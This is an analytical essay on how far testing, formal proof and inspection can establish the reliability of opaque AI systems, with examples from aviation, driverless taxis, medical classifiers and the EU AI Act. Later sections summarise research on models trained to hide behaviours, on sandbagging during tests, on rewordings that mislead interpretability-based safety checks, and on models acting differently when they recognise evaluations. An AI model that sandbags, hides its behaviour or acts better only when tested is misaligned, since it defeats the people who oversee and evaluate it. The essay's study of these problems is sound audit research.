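The best-known requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even this leaves roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that software meets this requirement. This would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the software, or 342 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

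Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a different method. They imagine an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. Somebody could have written software good enough for the airliner, but they would not know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini do not expect better statistical methods to help, because there is too little evidence to analyze.

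Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli find an exception for programs that have to act only occasionally and can be tested quickly. If a program gives one answer a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. A mole classifier is much closer to the exception, since testers can run it on stored photographs in bulk. But each photograph of a possible cancer needs a laboratory diagnosis, which a faster computer can't speed up.

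### Can other evidence make up the difference?

Testers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may know, for instance, that the same company has written good software before. Littlewood and Strigini take such knowledge into account, but find that it has to be very strong to matter. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will typically run for a million hours without failing has to believe nearly as much before the test begins.

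A company's record doesn't justify that much belief. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or 92%.

Finding and fixing faults makes software better, but with diminishing returns. In a command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures turn up early, and the rest can cause them very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If 10,000 customers run such a system all the time, each of those faults will cause an error for one of them about twice a year.

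Engineers can also combine systems. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together only once in 100 million if their failures were independent. In experiments with separately written programs, the failures were not independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The Copenhagen dispatch program likewise missed the same cardiac arrests as the dispatchers. I expect two neural networks trained on the same photographs to do no better, so a hospital that relied on a pair of them would have to test them together.

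The remaining option is to design the whole system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British guidelines for nuclear plants forbade designers from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. This amounts to envelopment. Testing can support an argument from error rates for detecting skin cancer, where people accept a few misses in a hundred. For disasters that must almost never happen, people need something closer to a worst-case argument, such as one based on a simple physical limit that works whatever the software does.

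The problem has persisted since 1993. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives a distance of 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

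That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 11 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 500 years to drive. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release.

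The hundred cars turned out to be a poor guide to the size of later fleets. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than people would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. In numbers:

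| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,023 | About 182 |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |

Differences this large can't be due to luck. The comparison could still be unfair, but Waymo has tried to prevent that. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, uses human crash rates from the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

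An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also supports this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than for human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they relied on mileage figures that Waymo releases voluntarily. The results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the study had few miles of data.

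Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the company says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. At the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, and a fleet with the same death rate would have a 5% chance of causing none. A single death in a crash involving a Waymo car would raise the upper limit on the fleet's estimated death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. If Waymo's cars also reduce deaths by 80%, driving about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they beat the 2013 rate. That rate covers all American roads and vehicles, however, so it is only a rough comparison for taxis in cities.

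The record also covers only some kinds of driving. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them, and none of its cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software did not recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that cars had driven into closed zones several times in San Francisco and Phoenix. The recall doesn't contradict the record on city streets, but it shows that this record is weak evidence of how the cars drive on freeways.

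### When the tests come from the wrong conditions

The *p* in the rule of three depends on the situations a system meets as well as on the system. It is the sum

*p* = Σ P(*s*) × fail(*s*),

where P(*s*) is how often situation *s* arises and fail(*s*) is the chance that the system fails in it. If testers draw their cases from the conditions of use, they estimate the right sum. If the conditions change, P(*s*) changes and the old limit no longer applies.

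Even a small change in the situations a system faces can greatly weaken the evidence from its tests. Suppose a system has passed 30,000 tests, which support a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000. Its owner then moves it to a place where 1% of situations are of a kind the tests never included. The system might fail in all of those, so the tests now support only a failure rate of no more than about one in 100.

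Littlewood and Strigini point out that a familiar way around this problem does not work for software. An engineer can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold any lighter load. Software has no general equivalent of weight. It usually fails because of a particular combination of events, so passing a test that looks harder does not guarantee that it will pass one that looks easier.

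The standard example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because of a software module reused from Ariane 4. The module converted the horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the value from Ariane 5 exceeded that limit. Durán notes that the module had worked on every earlier occasion, including all the tests for Ariane 5. More successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have made Ariane 5 any safer.

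A specification that stated the range of the input would have helped here, because someone could then have compared the limit with the planned flight path of Ariane 5. Durán thinks that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements, would have caught the fault. That seems right, provided the proof had used the new rocket's velocities and not the old one's.

But the Ariane module was ordinary code, and an engineer could read the limit in it. A mole classifier has limits too, since it stops working on some photographs, but they aren't written in any line of its code. Its developers can only list the conditions they tested and forbid use under any others. NICE's list of excluded lesions does this for DERM.

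### Over what range should people measure reliability?

Even within its boundaries, a system can be reliable for some cases and not for others. Suppose a classifier assesses 1,000 cancers, 950 on light skin and 50 on dark skin. It misses 35 of the first group and 15 of the second. Its sensitivity is 95% overall, 96% on light skin and 70% on dark skin. A patient with dark skin who gets the label "benign" could reasonably ask which figure applies to her.

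If an output is justified because a reliable process produced it, we have to specify the cases over which the process must be reliable. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman raises this general problem in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2024), which Durán quotes. Counting every possible input would be too strict, because AI systems typically work well over a large local range but badly over all possible inputs, so hardly any would qualify as reliable. Buijsman suggests counting only inputs that are similar to the actual one and bear on the same kind of belief.

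A specification provides part of the answer, because its boundaries exclude some inputs from testing. The DERM figures, for example, don't have to include moles under fingernails. Within the boundaries, Buijsman's proposal supports using the 70% figure for the patient with dark skin. The proposal is harder to apply when nobody knows which similarities affect the system's output, because an opaque system may divide its cases in ways that nobody thinks to check. Two chest X-rays can look alike to a radiologist, but a network can treat them differently because one has the word "portable" in the corner.

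The range can also be too narrow to give a useful estimate. If a hospital restricted the comparison to 43-year-old women with dark skin and a lesion on the left shoulder, it would have almost no cases left. A wide range gives a precise estimate, but one that may not apply to the patient. Choosing the range requires medical knowledge, or at least a decent guess about what affects the classifier.

### Shortcuts, and models that only look equal

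In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell huskies from wolves, using photographs chosen so that the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The program learned to look for snow and, as Durán describes it, mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a system relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but is otherwise unrelated to it.

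The usual test on held-back examples can't detect a shortcut, because those examples come from the same collection as the training examples and show the same snow. Adding more of them makes the estimate of *p* more precise for photographs of that kind, but not for photographs of wolves in summer.

D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that the problem goes beyond a few badly chosen data sets. They trained groups of models on the same data by the same method, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The models in each group did about equally well on held-back examples but differed more under new conditions. Some models for detecting eye disease did much better than others on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, and models for recognising skin conditions differed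 in how well they worked on particular skin types.

D'Amour and colleagues use "underspecification" to mean that the training data and the test score do not determine which model the developers will get. The term does not refer to the specification of a finished system, which can be complete. Rudin takes a more hopeful view of the same idea. She expects her set *R*, the models that fit the data almost equally well, to contain a simple model, whereas D'Amour and colleagues worry that the models in such a set will behave differently in use and that the developers have no way to tell them apart.

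Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that sensitivity to the starting weights may be built into how networks learn, so there is little reason to expect developers to eliminate it. The practical remedy is to test the system under specific changes, such as a different camera, a different hospital or wolves photographed without snow. This only covers changes that someone has thought of. It also multiplies the amount of testing, because each condition needs enough cases of its own for the rule of three.

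### Does an old record count after an update?

Developers often change their software. Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version they tested, so each new version starts with no test evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes roughly this position on driverless cars, accepting tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software.

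Engineers can often reuse some earlier test results after changing ordinary code. If they change the way a car displays its route, they may be able to show that the change does not affect the brakes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* considers this probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models. Defenders of the error-rate argument tend to leave out this drawback of opacity. People can measure an error rate without explaining the model, but without an explanation they have less reason to rely on the old rate after a change. D'Amour's models are a reason for caution, since a retrained model can match its predecessor on the usual test and still behave differently on the road.

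Waymo's 271 million miles combine all its releases. The company says that splitting them by release would leave too few miles for each, and that recent miles dominate anyway because the fleet has grown. It approves each release through a separate internal process and treats the record as a check on that process. This is reasonable, but it relies on the company's past success, which is limited evidence about a new release. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who knew only that 20 releases had been good would put the chance that the next one is good at 21/22. Waymo knows more about each release, for instance from simulations, but outsiders mostly have to take its word for it.

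Repairs need the same caution as improvements. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, so we can be confident in a fix only after running the software for a long time. In November 2026, five months after the recall over construction zones, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars. The reasons, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, were that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Whatever Waymo changed over the summer apparently had not dealt with every kind of closure.

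Throwing away the whole record after each update would be wasteful, and keeping all of it would be rash. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose something in between for cars that move to a new environment. They count the new evidence in full and the old evidence in part. In a much simplified form, if neither period contains a failure, the rule of three becomes

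*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(new) + *w* × *n*(old)),

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death in old cities and 50 million in a new one. If the old miles count for nothing, the upper limit is 6 deaths per 100 million miles. If they count for half, it is 2. The actual method is more careful than this and works with a range of prior beliefs, choosing the least favourable. But it still needs a reason to think that the new environment is no worse than the old one, and testing in the old environment can't supply that reason. An earlier paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), treats a new version of the software in the same way as a new place to drive.

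Developers can also limit the harm a mistaken judgement would do. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a policy called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with little exposure and expands as safe operation accumulates. The first passengers still take part in the test, but there are fewer of them.

### One egregious error

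All these calculations give every failure the same weight. Paul Humphreys, who gave the usual definition of opacity, thinks they therefore miss what he called, in a 2020 talk, "statistically insignificant but serious errors". These are too rare to change a system's success rate but bad enough to destroy its claim to be reliable. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that names suspects for the police and has a superb record until it identifies an innocent person. On Humphreys's view, people should then stop treating the program as a source of knowledge.

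Durán replies that this asks too much, because every algorithm will make some serious errors. He would rather find out what went wrong with the grounds for trusting the system, and he has a different response for each kind of fault:

- The error may be a fluke, such as a rare hardware fault. If the same error appears when people run the program again under similar conditions, it is probably not a fluke.
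- The conditions may have changed. A face-recognition program that worked well before the pandemic will misidentify some people in surgical masks. People should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers adapt the program, but they needn't give it up for good.
- The grounds may have been wrong from the start, as with the network that claimed to recognise criminals by their faces. Once people have better grounds for judging such a system, they should use those and revise their opinion of it.
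- Something may have been missing. NarxCare, a program that rates patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán relies on doctors and researchers to find such gaps by checking and debating the results.

The second response is the most useful, and it fits a specification well because "no covered faces" is a boundary that a buyer can read and enforce. The first is less helpful than it seems, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so nearly all its errors will reappear and count as systematic. Durán also concedes that nobody could launch the first Ariane 5 twice. More generally, his conditions cover what to believe after a serious error. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know beforehand how likely such errors are, and for that it still has to rely on 3/*n*.

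Humphreys is right that an overall success rate can hide the most serious errors, but counting those errors separately and setting a much lower limit for them may be a simpler remedy than giving up on reliability. DERM, for example, would have one limit for missed melanomas and another for missed basal cell carcinomas. Testers would need enough melanoma cases to check the first limit, and a few dozen would be too few to show that DERM meets a very low one.

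A single error can also matter, shocking or not, because other cases may share its cause. Kathryn's case barely changes NarxCare's error rate, but anyone who knows the cause can predict that the same thing will happen to other people with pets on similar drugs. Similarly, when one taxi was on a closed ramp, thousands of others could make the same error because they all ran the same software. Investigators then have to work out which other cases share the cause. With the pets, checking the prescriptions was enough. When the cause is somewhere in a network's weights, investigators may have to guess at it and test each guess on new cases.

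## What can inspection of the inside find that testing misses?

If the cause of an error lies somewhere in a network's weights, an assessor could look for it there instead of guessing from outside. People who recommend this often fail to distinguish between access, proof and explanation. Access means that the assessor can read the network's weights and the intermediate values it computes. A proof establishes that the outputs stay within stated limits for every input in some range. An explanation lets a person understand why the network gave one output and not another. An assessor can have access and a proof without an explanation, as happened with a set of networks for keeping aircraft apart.

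### Proving what a collision-avoidance network will do

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

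Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, object that the inputs vary continuously, so a fault could lie between the points that someone has tried. They wanted to prove statements of the form

*N*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*,

where *N* is the network, *X* is a range of inputs and *Y* is the set of acceptable outputs. Their program searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is not in *Y*. If a complete search finds none, the statement is true.

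The search is possible because each of the networks' 300 units can do only two things. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z* and returns max(0, *z*), which is either *z* or zero. Fixing which of the two every unit returns would reduce the network to linear equations, and a standard method called simplex could then find a counterexample or rule one out. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex first solves the linear equations without the max rule, then repairs the units that break the rule. It tries both possibilities only for a unit that it has repaired several times. Often, doing this for about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest.

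| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With another aircraft directly ahead, never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| With a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| With a distant and much slower aircraft, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
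| With a near aircraft approaching from the left, "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The last failure was a real fault, which simulations had also revealed, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it. The 35 failures in the third row were acceptable, because the networks had learned to favour repeating their previous advice. A proof can determine whether a network has a property, but people still have to decide whether the network should have it.

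These results support a kind of argument that the earlier conditions left out. The worst-case argument requires every permitted output to be harmless in every situation, and ACAS Xu fails it, since "clear of conflict" could be fatal when another aircraft is straight ahead. The proof supports a weaker condition:

*h*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) < *t* for every *s* in *S*.

The dangerous output is still on the list, but the network never returns it where it would do harm. Proving this requires access to the weights but not an understanding of them. A person who accepted every proof in the table would still not know why a network selected a strong turn over a weak one in a particular encounter.

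The proof covers only the network. If a faulty sensor reported the wrong distance, the aircraft would get correct advice for a situation it was not in. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic for speed. They kept the rounding errors small but acknowledged that this does not fully guarantee the results.

### What can people prove in 2026?

Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours of computing for the 41 proofs in the second row. At an annual competition in July 2026, three programs answered all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best program answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition.

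Networks have grown too. The largest in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the best program answered all 18 questions about it. Each question was whether small changes to the pixels of a particular picture could change its label, which is much narrower than the questions about aircraft.

A proof could establish less about a mole classifier than about the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The inputs to ACAS Xu have a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "another aircraft directly ahead" as a range of numbers, but nobody can specify which combinations of pixels show a melanoma. A proof could establish that slight camera noise would not change the label "benign" on a certain photograph, but not that the label was right. Somebody would still have to compare the labels with laboratory results.

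Even this modest property is hard to secure. One network in the competition, trained specially to resist small changes, labelled 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the set, a program could prove that the label would remain correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

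The programs that produce the proofs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to expose. One entrant reported proofs for all 200 questions about small image transformers, while the overall winner reported 123. The entrant that reported 200 had given wrong answers about other networks, and the people who set these questions had removed most of the cases that could reveal a false proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

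Transformers also underlie language models, but the two in those 200 questions had fewer than 80,000 weights each. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights. At one setting, the method could confirm the model's next word for about 40% of samples, and only under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. It also relied on a safety margin that the researchers chose by experiment. Proofs about everything a current language model might write are a long way off.

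### What each level of access allows

When a proof can't be obtained, access can still improve the search for failures. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main levels of access.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Run test sets and search for failures by trial and error |
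| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Use that information to guide the search |
| White-box | Weights, intermediate values and the ability to retrain the system | Search much faster, study the internal values, and bring out hidden abilities by retraining |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to the data or to decisions, and choose better tests |

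White-box searches are faster because the assessor can calculate how each pixel affects the output and change the picture accordingly. Someone with only black-box access has to estimate those effects from many queries. Companies worry that their weights might leak, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting assessors run any analysis through an interface that prevents copying, or work on the company's premises.

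They also argue, correctly, that a finite number of queries can never guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The rule of three relies on such assumptions, and even with them it gives no guarantee about any particular input.

One proposed use of white-box access is to check whether a language model flatters its users' political views. Tests can find examples of flattery but cannot rule out others. It would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter users if nobody could work out, from the values computed inside it, whether a user had said she was conservative or liberal. I doubt that many useful models would pass, since a model needs to keep track of what its user has said to hold a conversation. An assessor might also fail to find the information only because the method was too weak.

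Outside-the-box access, which covers Robbins's fifth requirement, knowledge of the training data, may matter more for ordinary classifiers. An assessor could learn more about a crime-prediction program's bias by asking how the police collected the records it was trained on than by studying its weights for months.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

Researchers have tested inspection tools by planting a behaviour in a language model and asking someone else to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to reveal it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

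The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. Tools for inspecting the internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training in concealment. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to push a model towards honesty, reduced success overall to 22.3%.

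The tools sometimes produced useful evidence that the agent failed to benefit from, because it used the tools too little, could not separate the useful evidence from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

Human investigators have also struggled to detect "sandbagging", which means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of internal values, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three they would have got right on average by guessing at random.

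The internal measurements did better than the transcripts because they correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models. But they also wrongly flagged honest models, and the investigators found the results hard to trust. In a second round, the investigators could retrain the models and got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, though it sometimes improved honest models too. Retraining requires white-box access but no explanation of the internal values, and it worked better than any attempt to interpret them.

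*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits, which test a model without inspecting its inside, succeeded mostly on models that mentioned the planted bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79), so the cases left for inspection are likely to be the hard ones. All these studies used planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that find those may not find behaviours that arise on their own.

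### When a synonym changes the reading

Many inspection tools use a second network to turn a language model's internal values into a short list of features that people can label. The labels describe the second network rather than the language model itself, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations also applies here.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about growing a dangerous microbe. For the original sentence, the strongest features concern pathogen cultures, and a safety auditor would block the request. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

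They tested such tools on five small language models and compared the 20 strongest features before and after a rewording. When they replaced one word with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same, depending on the model and the tool. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 did. Some of the features may have changed because the model's processing did, rather than because the tools were unreliable. GPT-2, one of the five models, predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word replacements.

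Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to calculate, one layer at a time, an upper limit on how far the second network could depart from the first. With special training, they reduced that limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. An auditor who relies on a feature list should therefore at least try several wordings of the same request.

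### When a system can tell a test from real use

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box audits work on any model, and that their results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Inspection tools offer no such guarantee, but the guarantee for audits holds only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Suppose a system misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real use, and it recognises 95% of tests as tests. It passes 30,000 tests. Only the 1,500 that it mistook for real use are evidence about real use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/1,500, or one in 500, instead of one in 10,000. If the system recognises every test, the results set no limit, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

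Current language models can often tell whether a transcript comes from an evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read transcripts and estimated how likely each was to come from one. Four open models had an AUC between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. On some sets of evaluation transcripts, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability above 0.83. These averages are weaker evidence on their own, because a model that called every transcript an evaluation would also score highly.

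A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one. The best evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) summarises. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. A safety test that a model recognises may therefore make the model look safer than it is.

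Developers have started to measure the problem, mostly by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for the language model Beam in safety tests and in ordinary use, except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a test is sound, although a high rate is a good reason to distrust it.

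More realistic tests would help, up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably infer from the task alone that it was being tested. Theorists have also proved, under standard mathematical assumptions, that a developer can plant behaviours in a model that no feasible amount of querying would reveal.

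### How much should this worry a hospital?

The risk that a system will recognise a test and behave differently is much smaller for a mole classifier. A hospital can save photographs from its ordinary clinics, wait for the laboratory results, and run the classifier on the same files. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, it cannot behave differently in the test than in the clinic. This does not work with a language model that holds long conversations or takes actions, because each output changes what happens next.

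Replaying photographs would not rule out a planted behaviour that appears only with some rare image. The hospital could reasonably ask who would gain from planting one. Few people would profit from making DERM miss a particular mole, but a criminal could profit greatly from a fraud detector that ignored certain companies. A buyer of the fraud detector therefore has more reason to insist on seeing the training data and to let outsiders examine the weights. Planted behaviour is hardly a concern with the Go program, because no legal move could hurt anyone.

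White-box access would still be useful to the hospital, because an assessor who has the weights can search for small changes in lighting or focus that switch the classifier's answer from "melanoma" to "benign". Testing on a few thousand clinic photographs might miss these changes. Once the search finds some, the assessor could take new photographs under those conditions and measure how often the classifier is wrong.

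## How do regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft accept opaque systems?

A hospital rarely has to judge a mole classifier from scratch, because a regulator has usually examined it first. Regulators approved products that nobody could fully explain, such as lithium, long before machine learning. They start from a written statement of what the product is for and decide whether the maker's evidence is good enough for that use. Robbins proposes something similar, but regulators must also settle how much risk may remain and who decides.

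### The intended purpose in Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, and many medical devices. Most of these duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider (usually the developer) intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The definition includes what the provider says in advertisements and sales talk as well as in the manual, so a provider cannot state a narrow purpose in the manual and advertise a broader one. For DERM, the intended purpose would include the kinds of patients and lesions it may assess, so it would cover both the system's function and its boundaries.

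A provider can't avoid the duties for high-risk AI just by describing a harmless purpose. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's commentary, points out that AI that is part of a regulated product's safety can also count as high-risk because of how it could realistically fail.

Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices, the origin of the training data, the test results, and any changes the provider has planned in advance. The documentation covers Robbins's fifth requirement and much of what Kroll wanted from records of design decisions, but it doesn't explain individual outputs.

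Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. These requirements would expose a mole classifier that guessed at random. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, since no single figure could suit both a mole classifier and a program that ranks job applicants.

### Who judges that a risk is acceptable?

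Article 9 covers the remaining risk by requiring the provider to identify the foreseeable risks of both intended use and predictable misuse. The provider must then reduce those risks and test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand, which makes an argument based on error rates a legal requirement.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page puts the measures in order. Providers should first remove or reduce risks through design, "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, they should then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate. They must also give users information and, if necessary, training. Providers therefore can't use a warning in the manual in place of a feasible design change. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

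Article 9 doesn't specify who judges, or by what standard. In practice the provider judges first. For most stand-alone systems, such as those that rank job applicants, the provider also carries out the formal assessment. For a high-risk medical device, an independent certification body checks the provider's work.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable, and argued for considering reasonableness and weighing costs against benefits. Legislators later changed the text, but "technically feasible" still looks stricter than the British "reasonably practicable", because it leaves out cost. Taken literally, it might oblige DERM's developers to lower the threshold until the program flagged nearly every mole, which would be feasible and would miss almost no cancers, but would make the program useless. A defender of the Act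 could sensibly reply that needless biopsies are also a risk, so the provider has to balance them against missed cancers. But the provider would then be weighing costs and benefits, and Article 9 does not settle how many needless biopsies are worth one cancer found.

None of these articles obliges a provider to explain single outputs; Articles 13 and 86 deal with what users and affected people may learn.

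The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reports.

| Type of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for instance in employment or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, for instance medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

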